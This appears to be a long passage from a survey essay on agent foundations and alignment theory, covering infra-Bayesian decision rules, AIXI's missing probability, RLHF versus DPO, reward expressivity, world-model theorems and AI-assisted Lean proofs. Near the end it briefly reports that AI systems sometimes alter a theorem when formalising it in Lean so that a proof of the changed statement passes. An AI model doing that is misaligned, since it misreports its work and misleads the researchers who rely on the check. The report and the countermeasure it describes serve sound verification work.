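The worst-case rule causes trouble when an agent learns something between choices. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which Appel and Kosoy posted under the names Diffractor and Vanessa, gives an example with two possible environments. In both, someone flips a fair coin, and the agent sees the result and says "heads" or "tails". In COPY, the agent gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets ½ whatever it says if the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

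If the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in COPY and makes no difference in REVERSE HEADS. Before the flip, it can work out the expected reward of each plan for what to say if the coin lands heads:

| Plan | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 1 | ¼ | ¼ |
| Say "tails" | ½ | ¾ | ½ |

The better plan is to say "tails". But if the coin has landed heads and the agent considers only the rewards still available, either answer gets 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Both answers then have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

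Infra-Bayesianism solves this by attaching a scale λ and an offset b to each distribution μ. The value of an option f is then λE_μ[f] + b, and the agent still takes the minimum over the set. The offset is the reward the agent expected from outcomes that did not happen. Once the coin has landed heads, λ is ½ in both environments. The offset is ½ in COPY, where the agent had a one in two chance of earning 1 on tails, and ¼ in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" is therefore worth ½ × 1 + ½ = 1 in COPY and ¼ in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth ½ in COPY and ¾ in REVERSE HEADS. These values match the table, so the agent keeps to its plan.

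A Bayesian agent can ignore the offset because it adds the same amount to every option. Here the offset differs between environments, so it can change which environment is worst.

Infra-Bayesianism is therefore a generalisation of both theories. If every λ is 1 and every b is 0, the set is an ordinary credal set, and if it also has only one member, the update is Bayes' rule. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, wrote the first implementation of such an agent and confirmed that with one member it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test environments. Appel and Kosoy first looked for an update rule for plain sets of environments, and enlarged the sets when they found no good one. For the enlarged sets, Walley's correspondence holds in a modified form, because part of the value can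 be a fixed offset that does not double when the payoffs do.

### Predictors

Kosoy and Appel also found a way to translate some problems in which the environment depends on the agent's policy into sets of environments that respond only to its actions. In a small version of Newcomb's problem, one box always contains $1. A second, closed box contains $10 if a perfect predictor expected the agent to take only that box. Otherwise it is empty. The agent can take just the closed box or both boxes.

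The translation uses one environment for each prediction and gives the agent an infinite reward, which Appel and Kosoy call "Nirvana", if it acts against the prediction. Taking one box then yields $10 if the predictor expected it and an infinite reward if not, so its worst case is $10. The worst case for taking both boxes is $1, so the agent takes one box, as if its choice had determined the prediction.

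One can object that the infinite reward only serves to rule out unwanted combinations, so the answer was built in. Appel and Kosoy also treated it as a trick at first, but according to a later note on their introduction, it follows naturally from a more elegant version of the mathematics. Either way, the translation works only because they added something to the original problem.

Aryal and colleagues tested their agent with imperfect predictors. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box is worth 10α on average and taking both is worth 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly on both sides of that threshold. But it was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the test involved no learning.

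### Learning from partial hypotheses

Learning theorists judge an agent by its *regret*, which is how much less it earns over T rounds than some target. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended a mainstream theory of regret to credal sets. In this framework, a hypothesis assigns a credal set to each action. In every round, the agent chooses an action and an adversary picks a distribution from that action's set. The target is the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis.

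Aryal and colleagues give an example with two slot machine arms. Arm 1 pays out with a chance between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a chance between 0.4 and 0.8. The target is 0.4 per round, the least that arm 2 can earn on average. If the actual chances are 0.7 and 0.4, an agent that always pulls arm 2 earns 0.3 per round less than it could, but it has no regret by this definition. The definition becomes more demanding if the agent also considers the hypothesis that arm 1 pays out with a chance of at least 0.6. That hypothesis is also true, so an algorithm with low regret under every hypothesis must earn close to 0.6 per round or more. How well the agent exploits a favorable environment therefore depends on which partial hypotheses it considers.

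The mainstream theory, by Dylan Foster and colleagues, measures the difficulty of a learning problem by its *decision-estimation coefficient*. Roughly, this is the regret that the agent cannot avoid under hypotheses too similar to its current estimate to tell apart, where a number ε sets how similar they must be. Appel and Kosoy changed the definition in three ways:

- Similarity now runs in one direction. A hypothesis that allows any chance of heads from 0.4 to 0.7 is at distance zero from an estimate of 0.5, because it could have produced the same data. The estimate does not have to cover everything the hypothesis allows.
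- The agent's expected reward now comes from its estimate, because the hypothesis gives only a worst case.
- The sharp cutoff at ε is now gradual, so that hypotheses slightly beyond it still count in part.

With the new coefficient, they could determine which problems an agent can learn with regret below T raised to some power less than 1, if the agent can estimate well enough. They made the estimates with a simulated prediction market, in which each hypothesis places bets and gains wealth if the market's odds are wrong. The idea came partly from earlier work by Garrabrant and others on reasoning about logical facts.

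The new theory generalises the mainstream one, whose models are the special case in which every credal set has one member. The generalisation required changes to the mainstream theory, and it does not reproduce all the old results. It is somewhat less precise because its lower bounds are much weaker. If the coefficient shrinks like the square root of ε, for example, the upper bound on regret grows like T^(3/4) and the lower bound only like T^(1/2), ignoring the estimation term.

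The framework also improved on existing regret bounds for two kinds of problem. One is the *robust Markov decision process*, in which the agent moves between states and an adversary chooses each transition from a credal set. This is equivalent to a two-player zero-sum game, so bounds for such games carry over. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3), where T is the number of episodes, and Appel and Kosoy's grows like T^(1/2). For a million episodes, this reduces the bound from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the problem. The other is the robust linear bandit, which Kosoy had introduced in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). The earlier bound grew with the square of the number of dimensions, while the new one grows linearly, as for ordinary linear bandits.

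Neither result came with a fast algorithm. In October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time algorithm for a class of robust linear bandits that still has regret of about √T. They also showed that several small extensions of this class are NP-hard, so these probably have no fast algorithm.

Their class contains the ordinary linear bandit without any change to either theory. In that problem, the agent picks a vector x and receives a random reward with mean θ·x, where θ is an unknown vector. In the translation, the hypothesis for θ allows every reward distribution with mean θ·x. The worst-case mean is then also θ·x, so regret means the same thing in both problems. Any algorithm for the robust problem therefore solves the ordinary one, and the known lower bound of order √T for the ordinary problem applies to the robust one.

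### The cost of planning for the worst

A natural objection to infra-Bayesianism is that the worst case is always terrible, since anyone might have a stroke in the next few seconds. An agent can partly avoid this problem by assigning ordinary probabilities to its hypotheses and considering the worst case only within each one. A hypothesis can put a limit on the chance of a stroke, so the agent is pessimistic only about what its hypotheses leave open.

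Aryal and colleagues measured how this pessimism affects an agent's regret. Their agents chose between two arms that gave a reward 30 and 70 percent of the time. In "risky" worlds the better arm also had a small chance of a reward of −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a specific probability to being in a risky world. When 99 percent of worlds were risky, its median regret was 9.6, the same as for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. A Bayesian agent whose prior was that only 1 percent were risky had a median regret of 609.6. But when only 1 percent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

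The infra-Bayesian agent does better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but in a mostly safe world it does much worse than one with a good prior. A Bayesian agent does not need a precisely correct prior to do well. In the earlier example with two ranges, a uniform prior would also have led it to choose arm 2, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge.

### AIXI's missing probability

AIXI is also connected to credal sets through a technical problem in its definition. Some of the programs in its weighted average stop producing output, so their predictions can add up to less than 1. No algorithm can identify and remove all of these programs. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare two ways to interpret the missing probability. The usual one treats it as the chance that the interaction ends, which amounts to the agent's death. Their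 alternative treats it as ignorance about how the interaction continues. The agent's beliefs are then a credal set containing every distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the incomplete prediction does.

Wyeth and Hutter proved that the worst-case value over this set equals AIXI's standard value if there are finitely many possible rewards, the lowest of which is 0. The worst continuation is then a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death.

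They also give an environment in which the condition fails. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time it has a 50 percent chance of ending the interaction before the reward is given. The reward in round t is weighted by 2^(−t).

1. Always choosing action 1 is worth ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which is 1.
2. An agent that always chooses action 2 has a chance of 2^(−t) of receiving payment t. If the missing probability means death, this is worth 2(¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …), which is 2/3.
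3. If it means ignorance and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst continuation pays 1 forever. The expected payment in round t is then 1 + 2^(−t), and the total is 4/3.

Action 1 is therefore better under the first interpretation and action 2 is better under the second. If 0 were also a possible reward, action 2 would have a value of 2/3 under both.

The two interpretations thus share a special case, the standard, unaltered version of AIXI. More generally, if utilities are never negative, one can translate any worst-case value of this kind into an ordinary expected utility by giving a history that ends the same utility as its worst continuation. This is why these credal sets do not need the offsets of infra-Bayesianism: an agent that maximises an ordinary expected utility has no reason to abandon its plan. The reverse translation fails because someone who interprets the missing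 probability as death can assign any utility to dying.

An advantage of the credal interpretation is that, for suitable utility functions, a program can approximate the worst-case value from below, which is not generally possible for expected utilities under the death interpretation. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that interpreting the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism about it. It also does not give AIXI the partial hypotheses of infra-Bayesianism. AIXI leaves bits open only after a program stops making predictions, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can require every other bit to be 0 and leave the remaining bits entirely open.

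## Alignment theory: formal ways to state what a system should optimise

AIXI and infra-Bayesian agents both receive their rewards from outside, so someone still has to decide what a system should be rewarded for. For language models, one way to decide is to show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score that predicts people's choices. They then train the language model by trial and error to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on people's choices. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the two methods have the same optimum.

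### Deriving the common optimum

For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model writes the answer y, let r(y) be the reward for y, and let β be the strength of the penalty. RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))]

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The best policy is the original one reweighted by the exponential of r/β:

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

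Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best, solve the equation for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Putting this into the first formula turns it into

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π*(y))

The first term does not depend on π. The sum in the second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of π from π*, which is zero if the two policies are equal and positive otherwise. So the maximum is at π*.

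Suppose two answers start out equally likely, with rewards of 0.1 and 0, and β is also 0.1. The first answer's probability is multiplied by e¹, or 2.718, relative to the second's, so the probabilities become 2.718/3.718 and 1/3.718, or about 73 and 27 percent. After the penalty is subtracted, this policy is worth 0.062, compared with 0.050 for leaving the model unchanged and 0.031 for always giving the first answer.

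DPO uses the equation for the reward. Both methods assume the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the chance that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Only the difference between the rewards matters, so β log Z cancels, and the chance becomes

σ(β log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − β log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)))

This contains no reward, so one can adjust π directly to make the observed choices as probable as possible. In the example, a reward gap of 0.1 means that people choose the first answer 52.5 percent of the time. With enough such choices, DPO also arrives at 73 and 27 percent, because 0.1 × log(0.731/0.269) equals the reward gap of 0.1.

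The choices do not fully determine the rewards, since rewards of 5.1 and 5 predict the same choices as 0.1 and 0. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, much as physicists do with potentials in electromagnetism. The resulting classes of reward functions match one to one with the policies that give some probability to every answer the original model might write. Adding two reward functions corresponds to multiplying their reweightings, so the correspondence is an isomorphism, like the map from a to 10ᵃ, which also turns addition into multiplication.

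That the two training methods end at the same policy is a separate result, and an extensional one. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved a version of it that holds for any set of recorded choices, however small. It assumes that

- both methods find the exact optimum,
- the reward model can represent the same reward functions as the language model does implicitly, and
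- the language model can represent the best policy.

People's choices may not follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best-fitting rewards are all equal, so both methods return the original model without learning anything about what people prefer. Kreisel had worried that the definitions of computability might share an error in this way.

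### Why the methods behave differently in practice

Swamy and colleagues compared the methods by training models to summarise text. Both methods used the same starting model, human choices and DPO training rule. In the two-stage version, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as judge, the two-stage version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher across several dataset sizes.

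This is odd, because the reward model learned only from the same choices and so can't have added any information about what people want. The result can't refute the theorem, so at least one assumption must have failed. One that may have failed is the assumption that the reward functions match. The reward model had an extra layer and scored each summary as a whole, while DPO's implicit reward is a sum over words.

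Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations. If the extra summaries made training easier, adding more should have helped further, but nearly tripling the data for the second stage made almost no difference. If reward models were better at exploiting varied data, the advantage should have disappeared when all the data came from one model, but it persisted. They favour the explanation that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries almost as well as one the same size as the language model.

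They then tried two tasks in which judging should be about as hard as writing. For two-word summaries, the second stage improved the win rate by at most about one point. In the other task, the reward measured how closely a summary matched one written by a person, and anyone who knows that reference summary well enough to score others against it could copy it out. The second stage gave no improvement there. Both tasks differ from ordinary summarising in other ways, but the explanation predicted these results in advance.

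Rewards and policies can be isomorphic without being equally easy to learn. Getting a reward from a policy takes only a logarithm. Going the other way is harder because a language model writes one word at a time, and the best probability for each word depends on everything that might follow. Suppose a model writes two words, each A or B with equal probability. The reward is 0.1 for AA and 0 for everything else, and β is 0.1. The best policy starts with A 65 percent of the time and, after an A, writes another A 73 percent of the time. If the original model followed A with A only one time in ten, the best policy would start with A just 54 percent of the time, although the reward is the same. A reward model has to learn only that AA is rewarded, while the policy has to learn probabilities that depend on both the reward and the original model.

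Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out which method is better when one of the models is too limited, assuming unlimited data and exact training:

| | Language model can represent the best policy | Language model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model can represent the true reward** | Equal | RLHF at least as good |
| **Reward model cannot** | DPO at least as good | Depends on the case |

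In the last case, the methods again perform equally well if both models have the same limits. Small experiments with GPT-2 matched the table. RLHF did better when half of the language model's layers were frozen, and DPO did better when the reward model was weakened. Rafailov and colleagues had found in 2023 that DPO did at least as well as RLHF, and Shi and colleagues attribute one of those results to a weak reward model.

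With limited data, the methods can differ even if both models can represent what they need. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. As the number of comparisons n grows, a reward model's error shrinks like (k log d)/n, while DPO's shrinks like d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the errors are about 69/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants. DPO does worse because the best policy's first word depends on many features even when the reward depends on few.

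However, the proof is weaker than it looks, because the first rate belongs to an estimator that is hard to compute. For a fast estimator, the paper proves only a rate of √((k log d)/n), and its lower bound on DPO's error applies only when n is roughly d² or more. With a million comparisons, the bounds are about 0.008 for the fast estimator and 0.001 for DPO, so the theorem gives the fast estimator no advantage. The experiments are better evidence. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, ordinary reward models learned more than DPO did, especially when data was scarce.

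Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that the reward implicit in a language model generalises worse to unfamiliar text than an explicit one, even with the same data and training objective, because it relies more on superficial cues from individual words. Statisticians call a model misspecified if no setting of its parameters fits the truth, and *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) applies the term to DPO.

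### Objectives that a reward function cannot express

The penalty in RLHF also affects which goals one can state. In the example with two answers, the best policy was a 73–27 mixture. Without the penalty, a mixture's value is the probability-weighted average of the two rewards, so it can never beat always giving the better answer.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formalisms for stating a goal, including rewards with penalties of this general kind. In each, a goal ranks all policies from best to worst, with ties allowed. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if it can produce every ranking that the other can, in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Two formalisms are extensionally equivalent if each is at least as expressive as the other. Subramani and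 colleagues determined how every pair of formalisms compares in expressivity.

The most common formalism is *Markov rewards*. Each step earns a reward that depends only on that step. The value of a policy is the expected sum of these rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. One of the proofs shows that Markov rewards cannot express a very simple goal.

An agent starts in either a left or a right room, with equal probability. In each room it presses a red or a blue button, and either button takes it to the other room. The goal is to alternate colours, so the two policies that press different colours in the two rooms should be equally good. Always pressing red and always pressing blue should also be equally good, but worse than the first two.

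1. Let the rewards in the left room be a for red and b for blue, and in the right room c for red and d for blue.
2. At every step the agent is equally likely to be in either room. The value of a policy is therefore the sum of its two rewards, multiplied by 1/(2(1 − γ)).
3. Red on the left and blue on the right must beat red in both rooms, so a + d > a + c, which means that d > c.
4. Blue on the left and red on the right must beat blue in both rooms, so b + c > b + d, which means that c > d.

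These contradict each other, so no Markov reward gives this ranking. A *reward machine*, which adds a finite memory, can give it by storing the last button pressed and giving a reward of 1 whenever the agent presses the other one. *Linear temporal logic* can also give this ranking. One writes a statement about the sequence of events, such as "after red the agent presses blue, and after blue it presses red", and values a policy by the probability that the statement is true.

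A Markov reward fails here only if it has to rank all the policies correctly. If any alternating policy will do, a Markov reward can easily make pressing red on the left and blue on the right the single best policy. A Markov reward could also depend on the last button pressed if that button were part of the environment's state, but Subramani and colleagues did not allow this, because they required both formalisms to describe the same environment.

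When nothing happens by chance, temporal logic cannot rank three policies first, second and third, because a statement is either true or false under each policy. Markov rewards can do this easily. But temporal logic can state absolute prohibitions, such as never entering a certain room. A policy that has any fixed, nonzero chance of entering at each step will eventually enter, so its value is 0, while a policy that never enters has the value 1. With Markov rewards, a small enough chance of entering always makes only a small difference. If each step outside the room earns 1 and γ is 0.99, never entering is worth 100, and entering with a chance of one in 100,000 per step is worth 99.9.

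Subramani and colleagues found three groups of equally expressive formalisms, but some of the translations would be hard to use. One formalism averages an arbitrary function of the agent's whole history. Another adds up Markov rewards and applies an arbitrary function to the total before averaging. The second can express anything the first can, because the total can encode the history. With nine possible steps, for example, one can number them from 0 to 8, use the numbers as rewards and set the discount factor γ to 1/10. A history that begins with steps 3, 1 and 4 then has a total of 3.14…, and the function can recover every step from the digits. This resembles Gödel's numbering of formulas, but the histories are infinite, so the total needs infinitely many digits, and an ordinary computer number stores only about sixteen. Another translation needs a separate reward function for every possible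 step, which could mean 40,000 reward functions for 100 states and four actions.

How much expressive power anyone needs is debatable. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences between lotteries that meet four conditions are equivalent to maximising an expected utility. So if an environment has finitely many possible histories, any ranking of the resulting lotteries that doesn't match the expected value of some function of the history must break either continuity or independence, two of the four conditions. One goal that does this is to succeed at least half the time, with no credit for doing better. Someone who considers the conditions essential to rationality could dismiss such goals, but Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened independence because reasonable people seem to break it.

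The ordering also assumes that policies depend only on the current state. Some results change if policies can also use the past. Formalisms that consider only the discounted frequency of each step are near the top of the original ordering, but with history-dependent policies they can no longer express everything that a reward machine can. Subramani and colleagues left part of the comparison open for such policies.

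They also did not study how hard each formalism is to optimise, though they suspected that the most expressive ones are intractable. Later work on RLHF and DPO suggests that expressive power is a poor guide to this difficulty, since two ways of representing the same goals can require very different amounts of data. Swamy and colleagues also discuss preferences that form a cycle, like those of the three groups of raters. None of the 17 formalisms can express these, because each must rank the options. Swamy and colleagues suggest models that predict the choice between each pair of answers without giving either answer a score.

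## Whether alignment formalisms are converging

The translation results in alignment theory each cover one ingredient of an agent, such as its concepts, beliefs or goals. None shows that two complete definitions of an agent are equivalent. Levine's comparison of the economist's agent with the neuroscientist's comes closest, but it leaves one term untranslated. People who follow the field disagree about whether it will settle on a single definition.

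### What people expect

Altair expects agency to turn out like computation. He argues mainly that neither depends on what the machine is made of. Once people had a good definition of computation, they could prove theorems about computers without building any. He thinks Charles Babbage's contemporaries could have worked out the theory if they had considered it urgent. In his view, people already have enough experience of agents but don't yet understand what they know.

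The critic who called computation nearly unique also thinks such examples are misleading, because people hear about the elegant mathematics that later proved useful but not about the much larger amount that never did. Another commenter replied that most experiments lead nowhere either, and that thought experiments and mathematics produced Einstein's analysis of simultaneity, information theory and Turing machines. The critic answered that those ideas succeeded only because scientists tested and corrected them. That is fair for relativity, but Turing's analysis of calculation convinced Gödel without experiment.

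Altair also wrote that Turing studied computation to build better computers, but commenters pointed out that he was trying to solve Hilbert and Ackermann's decision problem. That problem set the requirements for his definition of computation. Agent foundations has many open questions, but no single one sets the requirements for definitions across the whole field.

Others expect several useful notions of agent. An economist might describe an ant colony as a market in which pheromone trails work like prices, a biologist as a single organism, and a cognitive scientist as a system that stores memories on the ground. If each description helps predict things the others don't, there is no reason to choose only one. A commenter on Altair's post argued that the study of thinking is already a broad field, including Chomsky's work on syntax and Darwin's on evolution, and that asking for a "theory of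 agents" partly assumes a wrong answer.

One can reply that matrix and wave mechanics also looked unrelated at first, so early variety is weak evidence against convergence. But for functions that take functions as inputs, logicians ended up with several notions of computability, some of which have several equivalent definitions. Alignment theory could likewise converge on a handful of notions rather than one.

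Another critic compared agent foundations with string theory, because neither makes testable predictions about systems that people can examine. A theory that can't describe humans or current AI systems is hard to trust about more powerful agents. Altair answered that he does want to make such predictions but has no theory to test yet, and that after three years he would not be surprised to need a few more. Another participant reported a modest success. They had predicted that language models could, without extra training, roughly imitate the kind of prediction AIXI uses, and an experiment apparently confirmed it. One former sceptic reported a dramatic change of mind and now wants researchers to treat even sociology and ethics more like physics.

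The sceptics object that evidence is lacking, and for now they seem to be right. Physicists could compare matrix mechanics with the hydrogen spectrum within months of its introduction, but no definition of an agent has faced a comparable test.

### Theorems about capable agents

A different sign of convergence would be a proof that all sufficiently capable agents share some structure, whoever builds them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem of this kind. By a world model they mean an estimate, for every state and action, of the probability P of each possible next state. (Other researchers use the term for anything from simulators to video generators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out.) The theorem assumes that:

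- the environment has finitely many states, its probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other
- the agent sees the current state, has at least two actions, and chooses without randomness
- its goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences
- for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance

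Anyone who can find out what the agent would do under different goals can then calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for goals of 101 steps and 0.0075 for goals of 10,001 steps.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.7. The agent will press it ten times, and must commit in advance to the door opening either at most r times or more than r times. The best choice is "more than r" for every r up to 6, and "at most r" from 7 onwards. Someone who sees a perfect agent switch at 7 can infer that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More presses narrow the range.

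An agent that cares only about the next step is exempt. It needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can learn nothing useful about the probabilities from such an agent's choices.

Competence at every goal is a demanding assumption. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, but the estimates were still accurate on average. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proved a version of the theorem that needs only good average performance and allows random choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment. But *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent is competent at only some of the goals, the same behaviour may also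 count as competent in a different environment, so behaviour alone cannot identify every probability.

Nayebi also proved that capable agents need memory. Suppose a room looks the same whether the agent entered by the red door or the blue one, but a box in it contains food 90 percent of the time after the red door and 10 percent after the blue. An agent that has forgotten which door it used has to make the same bet about the food in both cases. If the cases are equally common, it wins half its bets, while an agent that remembers can win 90 percent.

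If two agents do almost perfectly on the same bets, and neither remembers anything the bets don't require, their memories must determine each other. One might store "red" where the other stores 1. This is the closest of these results to a convergence theorem, but it depends heavily on neither agent remembering anything extra. If one agent also remembers the time of day, its memory still determines the other's, but not the reverse, much as with Alice's and Bob's latents. In a post about the paper, also called *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi leaves this condition out and suspects that the results point to a "universal agent architecture". The paper is more cautious and stresses that different tasks require different structure.

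A shared necessary property is much weaker than equivalence. Any definition of computability has to include addition, but the class of primitive recursive functions also includes addition and still leaves out some computable functions. Similarly, two definitions of an agent could both require a world model and still differ on which goals an agent can have or how it should choose.

The theorems also assume a formalism. Richens and colleagues define an agent as a rule that turns histories and goals into actions. A table with an entry for every history and goal would satisfy this definition, so it would "contain" a world model too. They acknowledge that the theorem does not show that an agent uses its model to plan.

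The theorem also cannot be used to choose between expected utility and the worst-case rule of infra-Bayesianism. An agent that meets the theorem's conditions for very long goals has in effect learned the probabilities. If its credal set shrinks to nearly a single distribution, both rules recommend nearly the same actions. The rules differ mainly when the agent cannot learn the probabilities, a case the theorem does not cover.

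### The six conditions applied to alignment theory

The table applies the conditions from the historical cases to four pairs of formalisms.

| Condition | Causal graphs and factored sets | Natural latents and condensation | Credal sets and infra-Bayesianism | RLHF and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent target | Yes: anyone can test whether variables are independent | Partly: people recognise shared concepts but cannot list them all | Partly: people can observe choices about Ellsberg's urn but dispute which are rational | Partly: both fit recorded choices, which may misrepresent what people want |
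| Agreement on examples | Yes: both treat two coins and their exclusive-or alike | Partly: they agree on a topic all the words share, but not on features only some share | Partly: they agree on single bets, but not always after new information | Partly: they agree in exact calculations, but not in training experiments |
| Coding | One way: some factored sets match no graph | Both ways for two variables, one way for more | One way: plain credal sets have no offsets | Both ways: rewards determine policies, and policies determine rewards up to a constant for each prompt |
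| Changes to fit | By design: Garrabrant modelled conditional independence on d-separation | Some: a weaker redundancy condition extends the match | Many: Appel and Kosoy added scales and offsets | By design: Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from RLHF |
| People who knew both | Yes: Garrabrant knew Pearl's work | Yes: Eisenstat knew Wentworth's work | Yes: Appel and Kosoy began with plain sets | Yes: many groups train models both ways |
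| General framework | Partly: the translation omits interventions | Yes: Eisenstat's theorem covers models with latent variables in general | Yes: infra-Bayesianism contains both credal sets and Bayes' rule | Partly: the comparison of 17 formalisms covers goals but not training |

Many of the entries are favourable to convergence, but in three of the four columns one formalism was built from the other or as a generalisation of it, so their agreement is less surprising. Natural latents and condensation are the most interesting pair because neither was built from the other or as a generalisation of it.

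The table covers only ingredients of agency, so it makes the target look more fixed than it is. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair lists examples that a theory of optimisation and agency should clarify, including a ball rolling down a hill, a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle, biological evolution and humans. Logicians agreed that addition and Ackermann's function were calculable before they agreed on a definition of calculability. People agree that humans are agents, but they don't agree about evolution, so a definition of agency that excludes evolution has not clearly failed.

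The theories also rarely address the same problem. The exclusive-or of two coins appears in both factored sets and condensation, but Garrabrant used it to distinguish structural independence from coincidence, while in condensation it shows that a perfect filing system may not exist. These results could not contradict each other. Both quantum theories, by contrast, had to match the same energy levels for hydrogen. Ellsberg's urn and Newcomb's problem could serve as common tests for theories of belief and choice, though not for theories of concepts.

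Most of the translators worked on at least one of the formalisms they translated. Garrabrant and Eisenstat co-wrote the translation of causal graphs into factored sets, and Hutter helped connect his own AIXI to credal sets. Authors can choose definitions that will translate well, which makes agreement less informative, though the proofs are no less reliable. Church, Kleene and Turing also translated their own formalisms. RLHF and DPO have had the most outside scrutiny, and separate groups found several conditions under which they are not equivalent. Clearer explanations would make it easier for outsiders to check the other formalisms. *Proof section to an introduction to credal sets and infra-Bayesianism*, for example, works through one of the original infra-Bayesian proofs in more detail.

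Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus launched Resolution, a nonprofit, in 2026 to bring separate lines of alignment theory together. Agent foundations is one of the areas it hopes to connect with others. Its founders argue that groups that share ideas only every six months will have very few exchanges if superintelligence is a few years away. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

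### Proofs by AI systems

AI systems can now find difficult proofs and write them in the proof assistant Lean, but agent foundations researchers were slow to benefit. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a discussion that began in March 2026, one of Lorell's collaborators reported that language models were good at finding known results and increasingly good at code, but "almost always useless" for anything novel.

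Later in 2026 Lorell used language models to prove a theorem that he and Wentworth had failed to prove. A latent variable can contain randomness of its own, which makes it harder to work with than a function of the observations. The two had thought they had a proof that whenever an approximate natural latent exists, some function of the observations is also one, with at most nine times the total error, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in it. In *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, Lorell reports that he obtained a Lean proof after about a month of work with the models, but with an error factor of 1,771 instead of nine.

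That factor is too large to be very useful. If the original errors add up to 0.001 bits, it allows an error of 1.77 bits, which is more than a yes-or-no variable can contain. Other people, also using AI, reduced the factor to 698, 517, 96 and then less than 7, which allows an error of at most 0.007 bits in the same example. They also found an example that rules out any factor of 2 or less, and proved a version for any number of observations.

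It is less clear how much anyone learned. Lorell had not studied the first proof closely and hoped a simpler one would be more revealing. One person who helped improve the bound did not think the problem was particularly important for research on natural abstractions.

A commenter worried that the AI might have proved something other than the intended theorem. A good check was available because someone else had already written the conjecture in Lean, independently and without AI. A short addition to Lorell's proof covered that version too. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes the general problem that AI systems sometimes change a theorem when they translate it into Lean, and a proof of the altered version still passes. Its solution is to have a separate agent write and review the statement before the search for a proof begins.

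*Asking the Right Question* (2026) is optimistic about this division of labour because the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is short, while its proof runs to hundreds of pages. An equivalence between two definitions of an agent would be harder to check, because the statement has to include both definitions and say what "equivalent" means. If "equivalent" required only a one-to-one correspondence between the expressions of two formalisms, Lean would accept a proof of equivalence for any two formalisms with infinite lists of expressions. These include Turing machines and primitive recursive definitions, even though they do not define the same functions.

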